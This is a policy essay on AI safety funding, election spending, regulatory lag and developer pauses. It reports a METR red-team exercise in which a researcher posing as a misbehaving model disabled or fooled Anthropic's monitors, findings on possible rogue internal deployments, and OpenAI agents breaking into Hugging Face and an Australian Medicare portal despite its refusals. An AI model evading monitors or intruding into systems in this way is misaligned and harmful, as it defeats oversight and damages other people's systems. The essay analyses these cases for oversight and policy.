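METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is the best test of efforts to build capacity outside the companies. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than five times its contributions for all of 2024, although donors may pay the commitments over several years.

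METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that METR's share was about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. Its other supporters include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. METR lists them without amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

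METR takes no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its policy on employee donations used to be less strict. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR still accepts free use of the companies' models, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

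METR's *Progress Report* (2026) tells supporters what their money paid for between March and June. The main item was a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. As part of the study, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. (If Anthropic had been monitoring the researcher's notes as well, it would have caught the researcher almost immediately.)

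These findings are useful, and no investor would have had much reason to pay for them, but there is less evidence that they changed a decision. METR had its clearest influence earlier, and at much lower cost, when it developed an early version of if-then commitments. Many developers, including Anthropic, adopted policies built on the idea, but METR had no way to make Anthropic keep its pledge to pause.

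METR may also find its new money hard to spend. Barnes has said that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It had about 30 staff in the spring, and it competes with the developers for the same people. METR's best-paid employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, while an experienced researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that, so another $71 million would probably buy less evaluation than the current $71 million.

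### Other safety money

Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety funding, and the known amounts cover different periods and purposes.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's donors | About $71 million, committed over six months of 2026 | Evaluations, risk assessments and investigations |
| Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI | About $26 million in 2026 | Research on trends in AI |
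| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | About $40 million | Technical safety research |
| UK AISI's Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in July 2025 | Grants for alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, pledged in October 2025 with no deadline | Health research and resilience to AI risks |

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than the rest, but the foundation controls OpenAI and did not say how much of the money would go toward reducing AI risks. The Alignment Project combines public and private money, and its first backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

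The companies also fund their own safety work, but outsiders can rarely check how much. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had by then secured, spread over four years, to work out how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share. A donor's grant is easier to verify because the recipient is outside the company.

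Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend an amount equal to METR's $71 million about every 50 minutes.

That comparison gives a sense of scale but exaggerates the imbalance. Much of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud services, and the figure excludes the companies' own safety staff. Testing a model also costs much less than training one. A better measure is whether evaluators can afford enough skilled people and computing power to check each important model before its developer moves on to the next. METR's trouble with hiring suggests that they can't yet, and that money is only part of the reason.

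### Money in the 2026 elections

Donors on both sides of the argument over regulation also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants a single national framework for AI. It had received about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to federal filings cited in Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. All other donors combined gave less than $1 million. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to a *New York Times* report cited in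 Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The main rival network, Public First, favours stricter rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a connected nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on electioneering, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). The condition may have little practical effect, because if Anthropic's gift covers rent and research, other donors' money can go to elections.

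The filings leave out some of the money on both sides. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors, and it spent more than $5 million on them in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) also finds a transparency problem among the groups that want tougher rules.

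The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and other groups spent heavily to help him. He lost in June. It's impossible to tell from one race how he would have done if both sides had stayed out, and Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

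The general election offers even less evidence. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of both networks for The Intercept, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the candidates they backed in safe seats would have won anyway, so a high success rate would mean little. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans the networks backed in closer races lost.

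The money may have more effect on what legislators are willing to propose. Bores wrote a frontier AI law, and the next legislator who considers writing one knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety". The filings would not show whether this worked, because they don't record bills that legislators decided not to write. The $34 million in reserve could also deter legislators, even if it is never spent.

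Donors who want stricter rules can offer legislators some protection. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53. Public opinion may help too. In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. People don't always vote as they tell pollsters they will, but a candidate in a close race might prefer not to have that support.

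### Donors with interests of their own

Relying on donors can leave an organisation too dependent on one of them. Open Philanthropy recognised this in 2017, when it wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too large a share of any organisation's funding, and that it was less comfortable with its share at some other AI grantees than at OpenAI. The problem persists. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. If Coefficient lost interest, or was wrong about which risks matter, several organisations could suffer at once. METR's answer is to find many donors, which is sensible but harder for a little-known group.

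Some large donors also have ties to the developers. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky has since married her and now works at Anthropic. The community was small then, and a grantmaker that avoided everyone with connections would have had few experts to consult. But readers of a favourable report on Anthropic are entitled to know about such ties.

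In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that such ties compromise METR. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund his foundation and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Forbes put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth more than $7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all of the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit.

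That answers a charge of personal enrichment, but a foundation that owns Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. The link to METR is weaker. METR's published list of supporters names neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz's foundation, though the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds. METR has also published findings that embarrass Anthropic, including how easily a METR researcher got past the monitors.

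*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on tracing funding. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited. METR discloses the conflicts it cannot remove, and other evaluators who could do its job may have similar friendships. More donations won't fix this unless they pay to train evaluators from outside the same social circle.

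Safety funding can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a method of training models on human preferences partly as safety work, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. METR's chart of the length of tasks that models can complete has had a similar side effect. METR meant it as a warning, but The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes developers competing to beat one another's scores. Supporters can reply that the companies would have found other ways to make models follow instructions, and other measures to compete on. That reply is fair for work the companies would fund themselves, but donors have the least reason to fund that work. Donors can reduce the risk by favouring work that does the least to improve products, such as testing whether monitors catch a model that tries to evade them.

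Developers could instead pay for their own evaluation, as companies pay their financial auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would require the largest to do so. But an evaluator who needs the next contract may go easy on the client. Even partial funding can cause trouble. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company announced a record score on them, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

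METR avoids this by refusing company money, but it still benefits from free use of the companies' models, which a developer could withdraw after a bad report. METR could use some of its $71 million to pay for models already on sale, but it would still need the developer's permission to use the internal models that worry it most.

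## Whether governments can act in time

Even a well-designed evaluator's report, statute or donor's grant can arrive too late. Much of the disagreement about how to restrain frontier developers stems from different estimates of how much time governments have. People who think Congress has ten years will want a careful law, while those who think it has two will look for officials who already hold the necessary powers, or go directly to the companies.

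### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The legal scholar Gary Marchant described the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that new technologies develop faster and faster while the legal mechanisms for overseeing them are "if anything, slowing down", leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

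The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) describes how Congress tied its clean-air requirements to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating it. Once the agency did so, enforcing the requirements as written would have been absurd. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, which officials could raise but not lower, might become outdated in the same way.

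Some of the delay is deliberate. As Karanai Margan explains in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, regulators often wait until a technology has matured, because many inventions fail and early rules can be badly framed.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In his example, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. When the pollution became obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

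A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because it would still have to know what to forbid. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, thinks the dilemma is too stark, since people can usually predict something. In 1990, for instance, the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car had been in 1908. Frontier AI is somewhere in between. Nobody knows whether a model will one day try to escape human control permanently, but AI agents have already broken into other people's computers, and it is easy to predict that more will do so.

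### A simple model

An outside action can prevent a harm only if

*time to notice + time to decide + time to implement < time left*

The left side is the response lag. The time left ends when the harmful decision becomes irreversible, for example when a developer publishes a model's weights.

Imagine that a developer will publish the weights of a dangerous model in 60 days. Officials need 30 days to learn of the danger, 20 to decide what to do and 20 to put the decision into effect. That makes 70 days, so they are 10 days late. They could make up the time in several ways:

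- A duty to report dangerous test results could cut the time to notice from 30 days to 5.
- Standing authority, meaning a legal power that the government already holds, could cut the time to decide from 20 days to 5, because nobody has to pass a law first.
- A prepared plan could cut the time to implement from 20 days to 5, because officials would already know whom to call, what to order and how to check that the developer had obeyed.
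- Slower development could extend the time left. If the developer paused for two weeks, officials would have 74 days.

Any one of these would be enough here. In practice the stages overlap, and nobody knows exactly how much time is left. But the model helps locate a delay, which matters because a remedy for one stage may do nothing for the others, just as an emergency power doesn't help an official who learns of the danger on day 61.

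### How long governments have taken

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, about 64 months later. Negotiators took 32 of those months to reach a deal, in December 2023. Another eight passed before the Act entered into force. The remaining 24 months, more than a third of the total, were a transition period that the legislators had chosen.

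Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the original proposal dealt only with AI systems built for specific purposes. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a half-finished law. The lag was 44 months if counted from ChatGPT's release. That may be the fairer figure, since a government can hardly respond to a product before it exists.

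In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. It returned about a month later with clearer privacy information and an age check. The Italian regulator already had a law, staff and a procedure, while the EU was still creating all three for AI.

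Illinois took less time than the EU. Its governor signed the state's frontier safety law in July 2026, but the audits do not begin until 2028. The US Commerce Department acted much faster, issuing its order against Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released the model.

One way to compare these lags with the speed of the technology is to count how many times AI's "time horizon" doubles during them. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR measured a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025, while more recent estimates by UK AISI and Anthropic are close to four months.

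| Measure | Lag in months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement powers | 64 | 9.1 | 16 |
| The same powers, from ChatGPT's launch | 44 | 6.3 | 11 |
| Illinois' law, from signature to audits | About 18 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Italy's order, from ChatGPT's launch | 4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fable 5 order, from the model's release | 0.1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 |

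If the best model could do a two-day task when the governor of Illinois signed the law, the first auditors could face a model that does 12-day tasks if task length doubles every seven months, or 45-day tasks if it doubles every four. The estimate of 16 doublings for the EU is too high, because progress was slower in the early years. Assuming a doubling every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months afterwards gives between 12 and 13 doublings.

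METR's time-horizon measure has serious limits. Its tasks are mostly about software, and the company-like work that matters for safety can be messier. METR considers its results unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can confirm that the recent trend is continuing. A model with twice the time horizon is also not twice as dangerous. Most importantly, a law doesn't become obsolete just because the horizon doubles. A duty to report break-ins within 72 hours makes as much sense for an agent that can work for a month as for one that can work for an hour. The doublings matter most for rules tied to particular tests or thresholds, and for safeguards that a more capable model might defeat.

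### The Medicare breach

Australia learned in September 2026 that an intrusion by an AI agent can go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the government gave to parliament in November.

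| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI knows but has not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The government reads the email, confirms the flaw and closes the portal | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past agent runs. It began that review after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other platforms in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

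The company then reported the flaw by email to a public address for cybersecurity tip-offs, which staff checked "once a day", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the next few days confirming that the flaw was real, then told the country's signals intelligence agency and closed the portal, less than an hour apart. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. The institute heard after a ministerial aide texted to ask whether anyone had involved it, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

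Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also asked investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion. Officials also had reasons to keep the breach quiet for a while. The agency's head of security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise it without mutual agreement.

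OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But the government first heard about the intrusion 83 days after it happened, and the portal was closed five days later. A 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's, if it covered so small a breach, would have brought the notice forward from 10 September to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had nothing to report. Shortening that period would take better monitoring inside the company, or an evaluator there looking for this kind of behaviour.

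The intrusion was over long before anyone could have responded, so officials could only try to prevent the next one. They acted fairly quickly. The government announced the breach on 24 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. On 10 November, 47 days after the announcement, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). The legislation is due in 2027.

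Until then Australia has little to enforce. According to a news report reposted in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent broke no existing law and the police had opened no investigation. In the same report, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If he is right, OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would need to exploit a flaw.

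### A bank and an aircraft

Governments have dealt with fast-moving dangers in other industries, sometimes very well. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday, and by Sunday evening the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had promised to protect every depositor, including those with balances far above the normal insurance limit. The panic eased without Congress passing a new law.

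The American response to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX was much slower. In October 2018 one crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how pilots should handle the fault. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash.

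The FAA and the banking agencies all had the legal authority they needed. Direct evidence of the danger and a deadline made the difference. The banking officials could measure withdrawals by the hour, whereas the FAA relied heavily on Boeing to explain its own software. The banking officials also had to act before other banks opened on Monday morning, while the FAA had a milder remedy that seemed good enough and no particular date by which it had to choose a stronger one. It also helped that the deposit insurer had closed hundreds of banks after the 2008 financial crisis and knew how to do it over a weekend.

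The government took two days to respond to the bank panic, but it had taken years to act on the risk beforehand. A Federal Reserve review later found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed.

Frontier AI resembles the aircraft case more than the bank case. The developer holds most of the technical information, experts disagree about what an incident means, and a patch usually seems adequate. To act as quickly as in the bank rescue, a government would need its own information about what is happening inside developers. It would also need to agree in advance which findings require a stop, so that officials would not have to wait for a second incident before deciding.

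### Why governments may be too late

Pessimists' first argument is that governments may have little time. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Developers have commercial reasons to make bold predictions, but they also know more than anyone else about what their unreleased models can do. If their predictions are even approximately right, Illinois' auditors will start work at about the time AI development begins to run without human involvement.

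Automated research would also make problems harder to notice. It would happen during internal deployment, which outsiders see least, and it could improve a model considerably between quarterly reports.

American politics makes a quick law unlikely. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement in early December on which ideas belonged in a final bill, or on whether the Senate should have a new committee for them. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A dispute over which committee is in charge could delay votes on the substance by months.

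Officials may also lack the expertise to use any powers they get. Australia had a specialist AI institute, but the people handling the country's first known AI break-in did not think to call it for nine days. They treated the breach as an ordinary cybersecurity problem. That was reasonable for closing the portal, but it wouldn't have helped them learn why the agent ignored the portal's refusals or whether it would do so again.

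Waiting makes control harder politically as well as technically. Karanai Margan describes companies that grow quickly while the law is unclear, then use their customers as a lobby, until they become "too big to ban". Frontier developers are well on the way to that position. Millions of people use their products at work, and Anthropic's shares may soon be in ordinary pension funds. A government could have restricted a research laboratory in 2020 with little backlash, but doing so now would upset voters and markets.

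The pessimists' most troubling argument is that governments may have no chance to learn from the first really serious AI accident, because people may not be able to recover from it. Aviation regulators learned from the second 737 MAX crash because the harm was confined to one plane. Smaller AI accidents may come first, but nobody can ensure that one will be frightening enough to make a legislature act without being disastrous.

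### Why governments may be fast enough

Optimists reply that governments can act faster than usual when frightened. A breach that Australia considered minor led it to promise a regulator less than seven weeks after the breach was disclosed. Publicity alone can have a similar effect. American export officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company suspected of helping to smuggle restricted chips to China, before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. In October 2026, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese asset. The Commerce Department put the company on its list of restricted buyers 25 days later.

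The public is already worried. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. A new group called Irreplaceable has launched a campaign to halt all frontier development. The campaign costs at least $1 million and follows the example of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, says that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. In the model's terms, he wants to extend the time left because he doesn't expect Congress to get much faster.

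The November elections could speed up action by the states more than by Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments. They also gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. State attorneys general can act without waiting for an AI law, as they did in OpenAI's restructuring. In Congress, Democrats and a Republican launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that will assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. The caucus can't give developers orders, but it might help members notice problems sooner.

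Polls and elections are weaker evidence than they look, because voters who mentioned AI and data centres may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Congress could respond to those voters by passing a popular law on energy prices without regulating frontier models. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the auditing institute AVERI, is nevertheless more hopeful than she was a year ago. She told AP that there was "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because state laws are putting pressure on federal lawmakers.

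Many forecasters also expect artificial general intelligence much later than the developers do. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in the spring of 2026, their median date was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute's best generalist forecasters said 2047. The survey's definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so dangerous systems could appear well before those dates. The institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

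The optimists' best argument may be that much of the delay happens only once. The EU took 64 months to create its enforcement powers, but the Commission now has them. If it learned of a model that posed a serious systemic risk, it could open an evaluation without waiting for a new law. The next response should take weeks or months instead of years, provided the Commission finds out in time and is willing to act.

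### How much the forecasts matter

The value of a fast response depends less on forecasts than this argument suggests. Suppose the last useful moment to act is equally likely to fall on any day in the next two years. A measure that takes 18 months then has a 25% chance of being in time, because the moment would have to fall in the final six months. If the period is ten years instead of two, the chance rises to 85%.

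| Response lag | Chance of being in time if the deadline falls within 2 years | Chance if it falls within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 88% | 98% |
| 18 months | 25% | 85% |
| 64 months | 0% | 47% |

Nobody knows the real odds, and there will be many deadlines rather than one. But the comparison shows that forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive matter when deciding whether to spend five years on a comprehensive statute. They barely matter when deciding whether to build a system that can respond in three months, because that system is worth building under either forecast. Even under the longer forecast, the 64-month response is late more often than not.

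This favours passing a modest law early, if it creates powers that officials can later use quickly. It is a weaker argument for an improvised emergency response, which may be fast only because nobody has checked whether it will work.

### Speed and aim

A government can act within days and still miss the danger. The Fable 5 order is the obvious example, since the jailbreak that prompted it seems to have been minor. Italy's order against ChatGPT was better aimed, but it dealt with privacy because the regulator's power came from a privacy law. Italians learned something from it about how OpenAI handled their data, but nothing about whether the company's next model would be dangerous. Officials who rely on existing laws tend to address the part of a problem that those laws cover.

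Governments can also act too quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, as Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes. That leaves little time to find a new model's flaws before the military starts to depend on it.

Slow lawmaking occasionally helps. If the EU had passed its AI Act within a year of proposing it, the Act would already have been law when ChatGPT appeared, with no rules for models of that kind. The negotiators could add such rules because they were still working on the text. Amending a finished law would have meant reopening a bargain among 27 governments and the European Parliament.

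Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, which Croy quotes, people can discover a mistake in such a decision "quickly and cheaply", and the mistake does only minor harm that they can undo just as easily. An emergency order would fit this definition fairly well if it lapsed after 30 days unless officials published their reasons for renewing it, but not if it had no end date and no published criteria. The sunset clauses and compulsory reviews that Marchant and colleagues suggest would also fit fairly well.

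Croy objects that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and that a government can't tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. For AI, governments can at least tell which mistakes are harder to undo. A government that wrongly suspends a model for two weeks costs the developer revenue and annoys its customers, but it can lift the suspension, whereas it can't recall dangerous weights that it wrongly let a developer publish. So officials should be more willing to act on weak evidence when they can reverse their action and the developer can't reverse its own. They can't do this often, though, because after a few false alarms developers will go to court.

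Legislatures could also set broad limits and let a standing body of experts make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit, as Enow suggests. The usual objection is that this moves power away from elected representatives. Verfassungsblog describes the EU's partial answer, which lets the Commission amend certain parts of a law unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object. Elected politicians can still veto a change, but they don't have to approve it first. A similar arrangement in the United States could let officials lower a compute threshold within weeks, with Congress free to overrule them.

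### What would settle the dispute

Some of this disagreement should become easier to judge in 2027. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January, and Australia plans to set its own. If the next few serious incidents reach officials within days of discovery, optimists can say that governments have fixed a large part of the problem of noticing incidents. If outsiders still learn about incidents from a retrospective review or a journalist, pessimists will have a good case that the reporting duties don't cover the stage that takes longest.

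Congress will be a test of whether governments can decide in time. If it passes a binding frontier law in 2027, with duties that start within a year, divided government is less of an obstacle than pessimists think. If another year passes without one, despite friendly majorities, worried voters and a series of accidents, it will be hard to argue that Congress only needed more public pressure.

A government could run a drill to test how quickly it can stop a training run. An official would order a developer, without warning, to stop a real but unimportant run, and an independent observer would record how long it took for the chips to go idle and for the official to confirm it. Whether the result was two hours or two weeks, it would be more useful than another hearing on the government's readiness. A developer that trusts its own procedures should have little reason to refuse.

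The time left is the hardest quantity to measure. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher is one date to watch, though the company will judge its own success. Longer tests would help more, because METR's current tasks are too short to tell whether the trend in time horizons has continued, slowed or sped up. If progress clearly slows, a law that takes 18 months to pass looks much more useful. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, legislators who start drafting in January 2027 and finish in mid-2028 will be regulating models that can work on their own for about 20 times as long as those available when drafting began.

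## Whether restraining one company helps if rivals continue

A government that acts in time may still achieve little if it slows one developer while others continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company that pauses alone could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Executives give this as a reason for not pausing alone. President Trump made a similar argument in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

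This is the displacement argument, and it has four premises:

1. Restraint slows the developer it applies to.
2. That developer's rivals keep up their pace.
3. The lead passes to a developer that takes less care.
4. Total risk therefore does not fall, and may rise.

### Testing the premises

The first premise doesn't hold for several recent restraints. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but could still use the model internally, so it gave up sales without necessarily giving up any of its research lead. Anthropic's November delay is a better example of a slowdown because it postponed training.

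Rivals that depend on the leader may slow down if it is restrained. Developers that are behind read the leader's papers and train their own models on its models' answers, so they have less to copy when it stops releasing new work. But rivals could also speed up, since a paused company may lose customers and staff to them. They probably wouldn't get its chips, because Anthropic, at least, must pay for most of its cloud capacity even if it leaves that capacity unused.

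Anthropic's early history offers some evidence. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the customers, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public race by a few months at most. But Anthropic later caught up, which suggests that losing the lead is not necessarily permanent.

The third premise depends on which developer is second. If Anthropic stopped, the lead would probably pass to OpenAI or Google. The three are hard to rank by how careful they are, because models from all of them have broken into other organisations' systems. The change would matter more if the new leader published its models' weights, because it could not take them back.

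The fourth premise is the weakest, at least for the accidents that have happened so far. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal could not have done so if OpenAI had not been running it, whatever Google was doing. Fewer developers running dangerous agents should mean fewer accidents. The displacement argument is much stronger for a danger that appears as soon as anyone builds a certain kind of system and that nobody can contain afterwards.

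### A leader six months ahead

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of developer B, and both improve at the same rate. If neither pauses, A will build a dangerously capable system in month 12 and B will build one in month 18.

Suppose company A would reach a dangerous level of capability in month 12 and its rival B in month 18. If A pauses for three months, it reaches that level in month 15, still ahead of B, and the danger is delayed by three months. If A pauses for nine months, it reaches that level in month 21, but B gets there first in month 18, so the danger is delayed by only six months. As long as B keeps its pace, a pause by A alone can't delay the danger by more than A's lead.

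Now suppose A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when it builds the system, while B, which is less careful, has a 20% chance. A spends its pause on safety research, which cuts A's risk by one percentage point per month. These numbers are invented, but they show which assumptions matter.

| Assumption | No pause | Three months | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first developer to arrive can cause the catastrophe | 10% | 7% | 20% |
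| The same, but B adopts A's safety research | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| The same, but B pauses for as long as A | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Each developer can cause it, and B adopts nothing | 28% | 26% | 21% |

The displacement argument applies only to the nine-month pause in the first two rows, and in the second row the risk rises by just one percentage point. In the last row both developers are dangerous, so the chance of a catastrophe without a pause is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. A's long pause lowers that chance to 21% even though A loses the lead, because A's system is much safer and B's is no more dangerous than before.

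B's speed matters too. If B relies so heavily on A's releases that it moves at half speed while A is paused, it gains only four and a half months during the nine-month pause, and A stays ahead. If A's customers and staff move to B and it works 50% faster as a result, A loses its lead after four months.

### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI has published useful estimates of these gaps. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by about three months on average. A 2024 Epoch study found that open models lagged closed ones by between 5 and 22 months on individual benchmarks.

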